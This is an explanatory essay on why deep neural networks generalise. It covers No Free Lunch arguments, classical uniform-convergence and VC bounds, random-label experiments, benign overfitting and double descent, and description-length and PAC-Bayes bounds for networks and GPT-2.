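# What deep learning approximates, and why the theory of its generalisation is still weak

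## What does it mean to ask what deep learning approximates?

Deep learning is a family of methods in which a computer adjusts the numerical settings of a layered function, called a neural network, until the function reproduces a set of examples. Large language models, image generators and most current speech and vision systems are built with these methods. The trained networks are useful because they also predict well on examples not used in training, but no accepted theory explains why their predictions carry over to new examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is coming, but grants that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

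One way to look for an explanation is to ask whether training approximates a procedure that mathematicians understand better. The usual candidates are Bayesian inference, Solomonoff induction (Bayesian prediction over all computer programs, favouring short ones) and the training of an infinitely large network. To judge them, we need to know what training does, what it leaves undecided, and what would count as an approximation.

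### Training and generalisation

Write the network as f(x; θ). Here x is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and θ is the list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, of which a large model has billions. Between input and output the function alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps, for instance replacing every negative number by zero. Training also needs a set of example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss L(θ), a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats one update:

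θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the commonly used version, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every parameter and every gradient at every step, but that a theory is hard to build because a huge number of parameters interact nonlinearly and no one has yet found a simple description of real data.

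The update refers only to the training examples. New data appear nowhere in it. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6*, of an MIT course on deep learning, keeps two quantities apart. The training error is the average loss over the N examples in hand, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the loss on a single example. The test error is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the same source, E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], which researchers estimate with examples they have held back. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, so that

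test error = training error + generalisation gap.

Gradient descent works directly on only the first term. Isola uses a filing cabinet as an example of a learner that gets the first term right and fails on the second. It stores each training pair, returns the stored answer when the same input comes up again, and has no answer for any other input. Networks plainly do something else. Isola gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, random lists of thirty fruits drawn from ten kinds and asked how many were citrus. It was right on all five lists he tried. Five is a tiny sample, but there are 10³⁰ such lists, too many for any filing cabinet to store.

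Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. Some fit it exactly, noise included, which is called interpolation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, recall the quip that Enrico Fermi attributed to John von Neumann, that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make it wiggle its trunk. Networks tend to work best with far more parameters than data points, which is puzzling because a model that flexible ought to pick up accidents of the sample and predict badly.

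When many functions fit the data equally well, the training error alone does not determine which one a network learns. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one of these functions rather than another. It may come from the network's architecture, its random starting point, or the tendencies of gradient descent. The part that comes from the training procedure, rather than from an explicit term in the loss, is called implicit bias.

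### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learner, however clever, can do without a bias and rely on the data alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that is proved by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and the learner sees the values at m of them. The values at the other n − m inputs are free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the observations. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions, whichever value is chosen, so every possible answer at that input is equally common among the functions that fit the data.

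Their worked example uses the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and values, with arithmetic modulo 19 (only the remainder after division by 19 counts). The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0). A Bayesian learner who starts by assigning equal probability to every function therefore assigns probability 1/19 to each value of f(0), the same as before seeing the data. Drawing fitting functions at random and testing them on held-out points does no better, because nearly all of them fail, and if one passes, its values at the remaining points are still random.

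Most people will say that f(0) is 0, because f₁(x) = x fits. So does the cubic

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19),

because the added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. The two functions part company elsewhere:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 (seen) | 8 (seen) | 11 (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| f₂ | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

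Classical learning theory says that a small family of functions keeps the generalisation gap small, but this doesn't favour f₁ over f₂, because both belong to families of the same size. There are 19² = 361 straight lines, including f₁, and 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, including f₂. Fitting three points may prove little when the function is chosen from all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, but f₂ can be chosen from the smaller family instead. Adding the product (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to every straight line gives the family of cubics that contains f₂. Since the product is zero at the observed inputs, each line fits the three observations exactly as well as its cubic partner does. A learner who chose the lines succeeds if the truth is f₁ and fails if it is f₂, and the reverse holds for a learner who chose the cubics.

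Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they built the second family after looking at the data. But someone could have written it down beforehand, and counting functions would not have shown that it was the unusual one.

The learner can break the tie only by adding a preference. Preferring the polynomial of lowest degree, for example, gives f(0) = 0. In Bayesian terms, a learner who thinks f₁ a thousand times more probable than f₂ before seeing the data will still think so afterwards, because both fit the data perfectly. The preference for low degree is only a rule of thumb, and it does very badly on the simple function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs.

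The learner also can't get the preference from experience alone. Even if it has already met many such problems and seen the whole function in each, predicting the next function from the earlier ones still means filling in unseen values. The same counting argument applies to sequences of functions, so every function is an equally common continuation. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution with a toy population. Each creature computes one fixed function and survives each day if it gives the right answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

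Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think the usual reading of these theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good on average, is too strong. In their smallest example, a learner predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories, and any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The rules are equally good on average only because the eight histories are weighted equally, which assumes a world where the past carries no information about the future and learning is therefore impossible. Wolpert held that the user of an algorithm must justify any other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify his own too, and they seem right.

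A weaker result still holds without the uniform average. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias, and its success depends on whether that bias suits the problem. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this fit as an inner product, a measure of alignment, between two lists of numbers with one entry for each possible target function. Roughly, one list describes which functions the learner favours, and the other describes which are likely to occur in the world.

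The theorems therefore leave room for networks to generalise well on the problems people give them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that they do so because real data are disproportionately simple and networks are also biased towards simplicity, whereas a dataset drawn uniformly at random is almost always complex. This argument needs evidence about both the world and networks, and a definition of "simple" that does not assume the conclusion.

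### A case where "approximates" is clear

Statistics has a standard example of an algorithm that approximates an ideal in a precise sense. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing the data, and wants the posterior, their probabilities given the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. That product is usually easy to compute for one hypothesis, but turning the products into probabilities requires summing them over all hypotheses, which is often infeasible.

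Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the intractable sum. It moves at random from hypothesis to hypothesis, with each move depending only on the current position, so that the share of time it spends at each hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) describes the best-known version, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes a move from the current hypothesis x to another, y. If proposals from x to y are as likely as proposals from y to x, the algorithm accepts the move with probability min[1, π(y)/π(x)], where π is the target distribution, and stays at x if it rejects the move. The sum appears in both π(y) and π(x), so it cancels in the ratio.

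The smallest possible case has two hypotheses, A and B, where A has twice the posterior weight of B, so the target probability for A is 2/3. The sampler starts at A and always proposes the other hypothesis. It accepts a move from A to B half the time and a move from B to A every time. The probability of finding it at A is 1 at the start, then 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16. The distance from 2/3 halves at every step, from 1/3 to 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and 1/48.

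In general, this distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that for a sampler with the right target, the distance never grows with further steps, but it may not shrink. If A and B have equal weight in the example, the sampler accepts every proposal, alternates between them forever, and stays at distance 1/2 from its target. *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (2020) states that, in the standard case, convergence also requires that the chain can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle. The number of steps the chain needs to come within a chosen distance of the target is its mixing time, which can be impractically long.

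When we say that a sampler approximates a posterior, we can define the posterior without mentioning the sampler, say how far the sampler is from it, and state the conditions under which more computation brings the sampler closer. There is no agreed equivalent for neural network training. Gradient descent is meant to reach a low training loss, and it often does. But in the modulo-19 problem, 19¹⁶ functions achieve zero loss, and the goal of low loss doesn't specify which of them a network should compute.

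Without such a standard, the word "approximates" can become empty. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows how this happens with that ideal. Solomonoff induction is not computable, but one can cap the running time and other quantities in its definition, and the capped versions approach the original as the caps rise. This is a legitimate sense of approximation, but the definition leaves open which universal programming language to use. For any prediction method that a computer can run, one can pick a language and a set of caps under which that method counts as an approximation. Bayesian inference faces a similar complaint, since one can present any conclusion after the fact as the posterior of some prior. To make an informative claim of this kind about deep learning in particular, one has to fix the language or the prior in advance and then show that networks come closer to the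 ideal than they might have done.

### Three questions

Discussions of generalisation often conflate questions that need different evidence. Mingard and colleagues separate two of them. They call why highly flexible models generalise at all the first-order question, and study it on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. Training reveals the values at 64 strings, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, about 2 × 10¹⁹. A learner that picks one of these uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64 strings, but trained networks do much better when the target function is simple. Other flexible methods can also memorise random data and still predict well, so an explanation specific to neural networks may be too narrow.

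Their second-order question is how to make a network that already generalises reasonably well generalise better. Most practical effort goes into this question, through changing the architecture, tuning the learning rate or artificially enlarging the dataset. An explanation of why one network beats another by two percentage points may not explain why both perform so far above chance.

Another question is what training converges towards, if it converges towards anything that can be defined separately from it. Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, proposes that Bayesian learning on neural networks amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory, and that gradient descent is a less compute-intensive substitute for it. He calls this an early-stage sketch. There may also be no ideal to find. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory, modelled on mechanics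 in physics, that would predict the course of training and the resulting performance from the architecture, the data and the update rule. Such a theory could succeed completely without identifying any ideal learner that training resembles.

Finding the ideal that deep learning approximates would not be enough to explain why networks generalise. The Bayesian in the earlier example gives every function on the numbers 0 to 18 the same prior probability. A sampler could provably converge on that posterior exactly, with a known mixing time, and its guess about f(0) would still be no better than a roll of a nineteen-sided die. If training turns out to approximate Bayesian inference, explaining why networks predict well will still require knowing what the prior is and why it suits the data.

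## Why did classical learning theory predict that large networks would fail?

Every learner needs some inductive bias. In classical statistical learning theory, this bias comes from restricting the learner to a particular class of functions. The theory gives limits on the generalisation gap that hold for any data distribution, provided that training and new examples are drawn independently from it.

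If someone fixes a function before seeing the data, its error on n examples is an average over n independent trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). This bound doesn't apply to a trained function, because the learner picked it for its low error on those examples. In a large enough class of functions, some fit the examples by luck, and training may well find one of them.

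### Bounds for a whole class of functions

The classical remedy is uniform convergence. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

|true error(h) − training error(h)| ≤ ε for every function h in the class at once.

The guarantee then covers whichever function the learner picks. For a class of N functions, adding up the N probabilities of failure and solving for ε gives

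ε = √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.023. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, the class may contain as many as 2 to the power of 53 million functions. With 50,000 examples, the formula then gives a gap of at most 19. Theorists call this bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1, which makes the bound true but uninformative.

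When a class contains infinitely many functions, a bound can't rely on counting them, so the theory uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of a shopper who sorts mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the shopper might separate good from bad with a straight line. Lines can split three mangoes (not in a row) in all eight ways, but can't split any four in every way, so the VC dimension is 3. For a class of VC dimension d, the bound on the gap is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Uniform convergence holds for every possible source if and only if d is finite, which is a central theorem of the field.

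The VC dimension d can differ greatly from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx), for example, have one parameter but infinite VC dimension. In piecewise-linear networks, however, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) places it between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, for W parameters, L layers and constants c and C. When the parameters far outnumber the n examples, √(d/n) generally exceeds 1.

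Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the actual inputs. Flip a coin for each input to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees best with the coins, and average over many rounds of flipping:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

A class that can match any sequence of coin flips has R = 1, and one that can't match them better than chance has R near 0. For two-way classification the bound is

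true error ≤ training error + R + a term that shrinks like 1/√n,

so it is vacuous when R is close to 1.

None of this proves that a large network will predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a complex class loses the guarantee that covers every possible source but may still do well on the sources that occur in practice. The prediction of failure came from statistical intuition built around the theorems. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook as saying that functions which fit every training example are "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The usual advice was to keep the class small or to use regularisation, which accepts a worse fit in return for a simpler function.

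### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks could fit random labels. They trained networks on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes). They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with unchanged settings. For CIFAR10 they used small versions of the image networks Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and one with three. All four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. For ImageNet they used Inception v3.

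The table gives accuracy in per cent, with explicit regularisation switched off.

| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
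| One hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Test accuracy on random labels was no better than guessing, since there was no pattern to learn. Yet training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Networks also fitted CIFAR10 when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

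It is more surprising that SGD finds such a function than that a network can represent it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The construction projects the inputs to distinct points on a line and places one hidden unit's threshold just before each point. One can then set the output weights from left to right, choosing each to match the label at its point, because the units further right output zero there. For the CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights.

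A bound that depends on the architecture, the images and the training procedure, but not on the labels, must have the same value in both runs of the experiment. For the small Inception network, the gap on random labels was about 0.9, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least that large and can't explain the gap of 0.14 on the true labels. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the whole class. It also rules out uniform stability, which bounds how much replacing one training example can change the trained function's loss. Its definition takes the worst case over all datasets, including those with random labels.

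SGD reached the memorising functions too, so we can't explain generalisation by saying that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of the class whatever the labels. This doesn't rule out explanations that use the labels, or properties of the network that training produced from them.

Regularisation mattered less than the textbooks suggested. Zhang and colleagues switched three techniques on and off: data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images; weight decay, which penalises large parameters; and dropout, which disables random units during training. Without augmentation and weight decay, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all three techniques lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is a serious loss in practice, but guessing scores 0.1%, so most of the performance remained. Regularisation also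 failed to prevent memorising in most cases. Inception v3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on, though AlexNet with weight decay did not fit random labels on CIFAR10.

Mingard and colleagues recall that the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks don't overfit. They credit Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment came later, mainly with framing his question for a new generation.

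### Counting only the functions that training reaches

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights. Perhaps real labels lead SGD to a much smaller set of functions than random labels do, and uniform convergence would work on that set. Typical bounds replaced the number of parameters with the size of each layer's weight matrix and the distance the weights had moved during training:

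bound on the gap ∝ (1 / γ√n) × (product of the layers' norms) × (distance from the starting weights).

Here γ is the margin, the amount by which the network's score for the right answer beats the runner-up.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) computed such bounds for five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples n rose, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least about 60%. The bounds grew because the weight norms and the distance travelled both increased with n. These networks were trained using SGD on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021)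 tests one possible cause, that margins are unusual only near the training points, and finds no strong evidence for it.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any bound of this type could work. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The points were spread evenly over each sphere, and the number of training points, n, ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000. The network generalised well, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

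Next they moved every point in the training set S straight across to the other sphere and gave it the correct label for that sphere. The network misclassified every point in this new set, S′. Its boundary between the classes bulged around each training point, far enough to include the nearest point on the opposite sphere. A random new point almost never lies in one of these bulges, so test error stayed low.

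S′ is as typical a sample as S, because moving evenly spread points from one sphere to the other leaves them evenly spread. This defeats uniform convergence even if the class contains only functions that training produces and that have tiny test error. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a set of samples with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for all functions. At most a fraction δ of samples are in this set, and at most another fraction δ have a partner S′ in it. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, neither the sample nor its partner is in the set. The bound must therefore hold on S′ for some function trained on S. That function has an error of 1 on S′ but a small true error ε, so the bound is at least 1 − ε, even though the function was not trained on S′ and its error there has no practical importance.

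The argument for the spheres relies on observing a trained network, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove the same failure for a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input indicate its class, and D others hold random noise, with D much larger than n. One pass of gradient steps adds every example, multiplied by its label, to the weights. On a training example, the useful coordinates contribute 4 to the score for the right answer, and the example's own noise, now stored in the weights, contributes about 32. Reversing the sign of the noise changes the score from about 4 + 32 to about 4 − 32, so the classifier gets the example wrong. On a new input, the stored noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D), which is small compared with 4 when D is large enough.

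They conjecture that SGD does something similar in deep networks, finding a function that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training data. They acknowledge that their proof is limited to two-sided bounds, which also restrict how far training error can exceed true error, and that it doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation. But they extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over a distribution of networks.

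Two replies kept uniform convergence but changed what it applies to. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned function with a surrogate, such as one obtained by removing the effect of the noise. They bound the surrogate's error by uniform convergence and use this to bound the learned function's error. This requires showing that the two functions have similar error on new data, which is a large part of what needed explaining. Nagarajan and Kolter had made a related point about their linear example. Deleting the noise weights gives a classifier with a good bound, but that bound alone doesn't explain why the original classifier works.

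Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only functions that fit the sample exactly. This excludes the problematic pairing above, because the function trained on S doesn't fit S′. They obtain useful guarantees for linear regression with Gaussian data, and claim only that such bounds explain good predictions from exact fits to noisy data "at least in some settings". A more careful version of uniform convergence may explain why some networks generalise, although the usual form can't explain every case.

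### When fitting noise does little harm

Noisy labels also make the gap hard to bound. Suppose random label errors give even the best possible function an error of q. A function that interpolates has zero training error, so its gap is at least q, however much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no useful bound on the gap can exist in this case. One can still study how far the function's error exceeds q, and linear regression allows an exact analysis.

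Textbooks used to show test error as a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its test error falls while it picks up real patterns, then rises when it starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) extended the curve beyond the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. In the extended curve, known as double descent, test error peaks around that threshold and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

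A calculation for linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n = 100 examples whose p features are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and add noise of variance 1 to the labels. When several parameter vectors fit exactly, choose the shortest one, which is also where gradient descent starting from zero ends up. The average squared error that the noise adds to predictions is p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it:

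| Features p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

At p = 100, only one parameter vector fits the data exactly, and it may need very large entries to match every noisy label. With more features, many vectors fit exactly, and the shortest one has much smaller entries.

However, extra features can also make the shortest fit lose real signal. With 1,000 equally important features and 100 examples, it captures on average only a tenth of that signal, measured by squared length. For good predictions, the signal should lie mostly in a few directions where the inputs vary a lot, and the noise should go into many others where they vary little.

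Bartlett and colleagues turned this into a theorem about when overfitting is benign, meaning that a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the k directions with the largest variance and define two measures of how many directions effectively remain:

r = (Σ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with sums over i > k.

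(This R is unrelated to Rademacher complexity.) Choose the smallest k for which r is at least a constant times n. If this k is small compared with n, the error due to noise is, up to constant factors, the noise variance times

k/n + n/R.

The term k/n is the ordinary cost of estimating k parameters. The term n/R measures the harm from noise hidden in the remaining directions.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 major directions with variance 1, and 100,000 minor directions with variance 0.0001 each. Ignoring constants, k is 10 and R is 100,000, so the noise adds 0.01 + 0.01, or 2% of its variance, to the test error.

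The minor term can be checked by hand. Each training input's part in the minor directions has a squared length of about 10, and these parts are almost at right angles to each other. Fitting an error of 1 in one label therefore requires adding only a tenth of that input's minor part to the parameters, which barely affects the other examples. Each such addition changes the prediction on a new input by about 0.003. A thousand of them, with random signs, change it by about 0.1, and squaring that gives the 0.01 in the formula. If there were only 1,000 minor directions, as many as there are examples, fitting the label errors would no longer have such a small effect on new predictions.

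The minor directions must also have a small total variance compared with n, or the fit will store much of the signal in them. Few patterns of variance meet these conditions in an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the variances fall as k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. Many more patterns meet the conditions in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n.

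*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) narrows the result further by showing that when the linear model doesn't describe the data correctly, the shortest exact fit generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor as data accumulate. Exact fitting can therefore be harmless, but the conditions for this have to be verified.

### What the linear case leaves open

Neither effect is unique to deep learning. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* found double descent in decision trees and in ensembles of models, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites precedents from 1989 onwards. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Curth and others object that for several of these non-neural methods, the curve becomes U-shaped again when one measures size by the effective number of parameters. That objection doesn't address deep networks.

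The theorem for linear regression doesn't transfer directly to networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models in a space with very many dimensions, but Bartlett and colleagues note that even then the data violate their theorem's assumption of independent components. They leave extending the theorem to deep networks as an open problem.

A linear model's features are also fixed in advance, and they can matter more than the fitting rule. On CIFAR10, Zhang and colleagues took a kernel method, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and fitted it exactly to the raw pixels. The test error was 46%, slightly better than that of their plain networks. When they first passed the images through a network layer of 32,000 random filters, which respond to small patches of the image, the error fell to 17%. Both versions fitted the training data with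 no regularisation. The filters changed which patterns were easy to fit, and benign overfitting doesn't explain why those patterns suit photographs or how a network finds better ones during training.

Many researchers answer that training picks a simple function from all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems seem to support this answer but don't. Those theorems connect a small gap between training error and error on new data to the capacity of a whole class of functions, however simple or complex each function is, as with the lines and cubics in the modulo-19 problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction.

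## Can a guarantee be proved for a real trained network, and would it explain anything?

Uniform convergence sets a single limit on the generalisation gap that holds for every function in a class. Another approach gives each function its own limit, using preferences among the functions that are fixed before anyone sees the data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) includes a short proof of such a limit.

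Assign each function h a prior probability P(h), with a total of at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality again covers one fixed function, whose gap exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Now let t differ between functions, so that

exp(−2n t(h)²) = δ P(h).

Functions with a low prior probability get a looser limit. The probability that any function breaks its limit is at most the sum of δP(h) over all functions, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for whichever function training picks.

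A code supplies the prior. If a code describes h in C bits, and no description is the beginning of another, then the numbers 2^(−C) add up to at most 1. Setting P(h) = 2^(−C) and solving for t gives the description-length bound:

gap ≤ √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With n = 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a network compressed to C = 8,000 bits, C ln 2 is about 5,545 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the gap is at most √(5,548/100,000), or about 0.24. A network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, and the bound is about 15, which is vacuous. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, fewer than three per training example. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would require a description of at most ten bits, so these bounds are usually loose even when they are informative.

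This bound depends on the function that training produced, so random labels don't undermine it as they did the earlier bounds. A network that fits random labels on the 50,000 CIFAR10 images must encode those labels, since running it on the images recovers them. Nearly all such lists of labels take about 166,000 bits to describe (50,000 × log₂ 10), so the network usually takes at least about that many. The bound is then above 1, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general.

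This theorem counts a function as simple if it has a short description in the chosen code, and the proof works for any code fixed in advance. In the modulo-19 problem, one code could give the line f₁ a short description and another could give the cubic f₂ one just as short, and the theorem applies equally to both. It is therefore not the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues could not find, which would connect the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction.

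### From one network to a distribution over networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to a learner that draws its network at random from a distribution Q. The cost C ln 2 becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior P,

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln[Q(h)/P(h)].

If Q always gives the same function h, this equals ln(1/P(h)), as before. It is smaller when Q is spread out. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly over an interval of length 1, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in a stretch of length 1/8. If Q is uniform over that stretch, the value is ln 8, or three bits, while storing one exact weight might take 32 bits.

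In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this saving to obtain informative bounds for networks with far more parameters than examples. They trained networks with SGD to sort 55,000 MNIST digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and used gradient descent on the means and variances to make the bound as small as they could. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data.

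One network had a hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 parameters. Its test error was 1.8% after SGD and about 3.4% with the random weights. The divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which gave a bound of 16.1% on the error. (Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare; the square-root formula would have given about 25%.) Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the random-weight networks had errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous.

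A bound computed from training data is interesting because it might show *why* a network's error is low. It isn't needed to measure the error, since the 10,000 held-out images already did that for the SGD networks to within about half a percentage point. Here the bound shows that a low training error across a large region of weights is enough to imply some generalisation.

However, the guarantee covers only the random-weight network, and Dziugaite and Roy say that a result for the original network may require further structure. The bounds also fail to identify the better networks. The largest network, with two layers of 1,200 units, had the loosest bound, but its test error after SGD was 1.5%, lower than the 600-unit network's.

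### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The proof is difficult because tokens in the same text are not independent, and because the loss has no upper limit when a model can give almost zero probability to a token that then occurs.

In the 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one independent example. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing, which they gave a weight of α. With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 1 in 502,570, so the loss can't exceed about 19 bits.

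They also needed a short description of the model. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, far too many to describe one by one. They trained it from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but allowed only weights of the form

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw).

Here θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a list of at most 200,000 trainable numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) turns the entries of Pw into changes to the weight matrices. A short random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the description needs little more than w. The entries of w are rounded to 11 or 17 levels.

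| GPT-2 small | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted training | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so the first guarantee is informative and the second is vacuous. But a loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the right token, and a loss of 10.53 bits to about 1 in 1,500. The method worked for the restricted model, which often produced ungrammatical text and which nobody would want to use, but it failed for the useful model.

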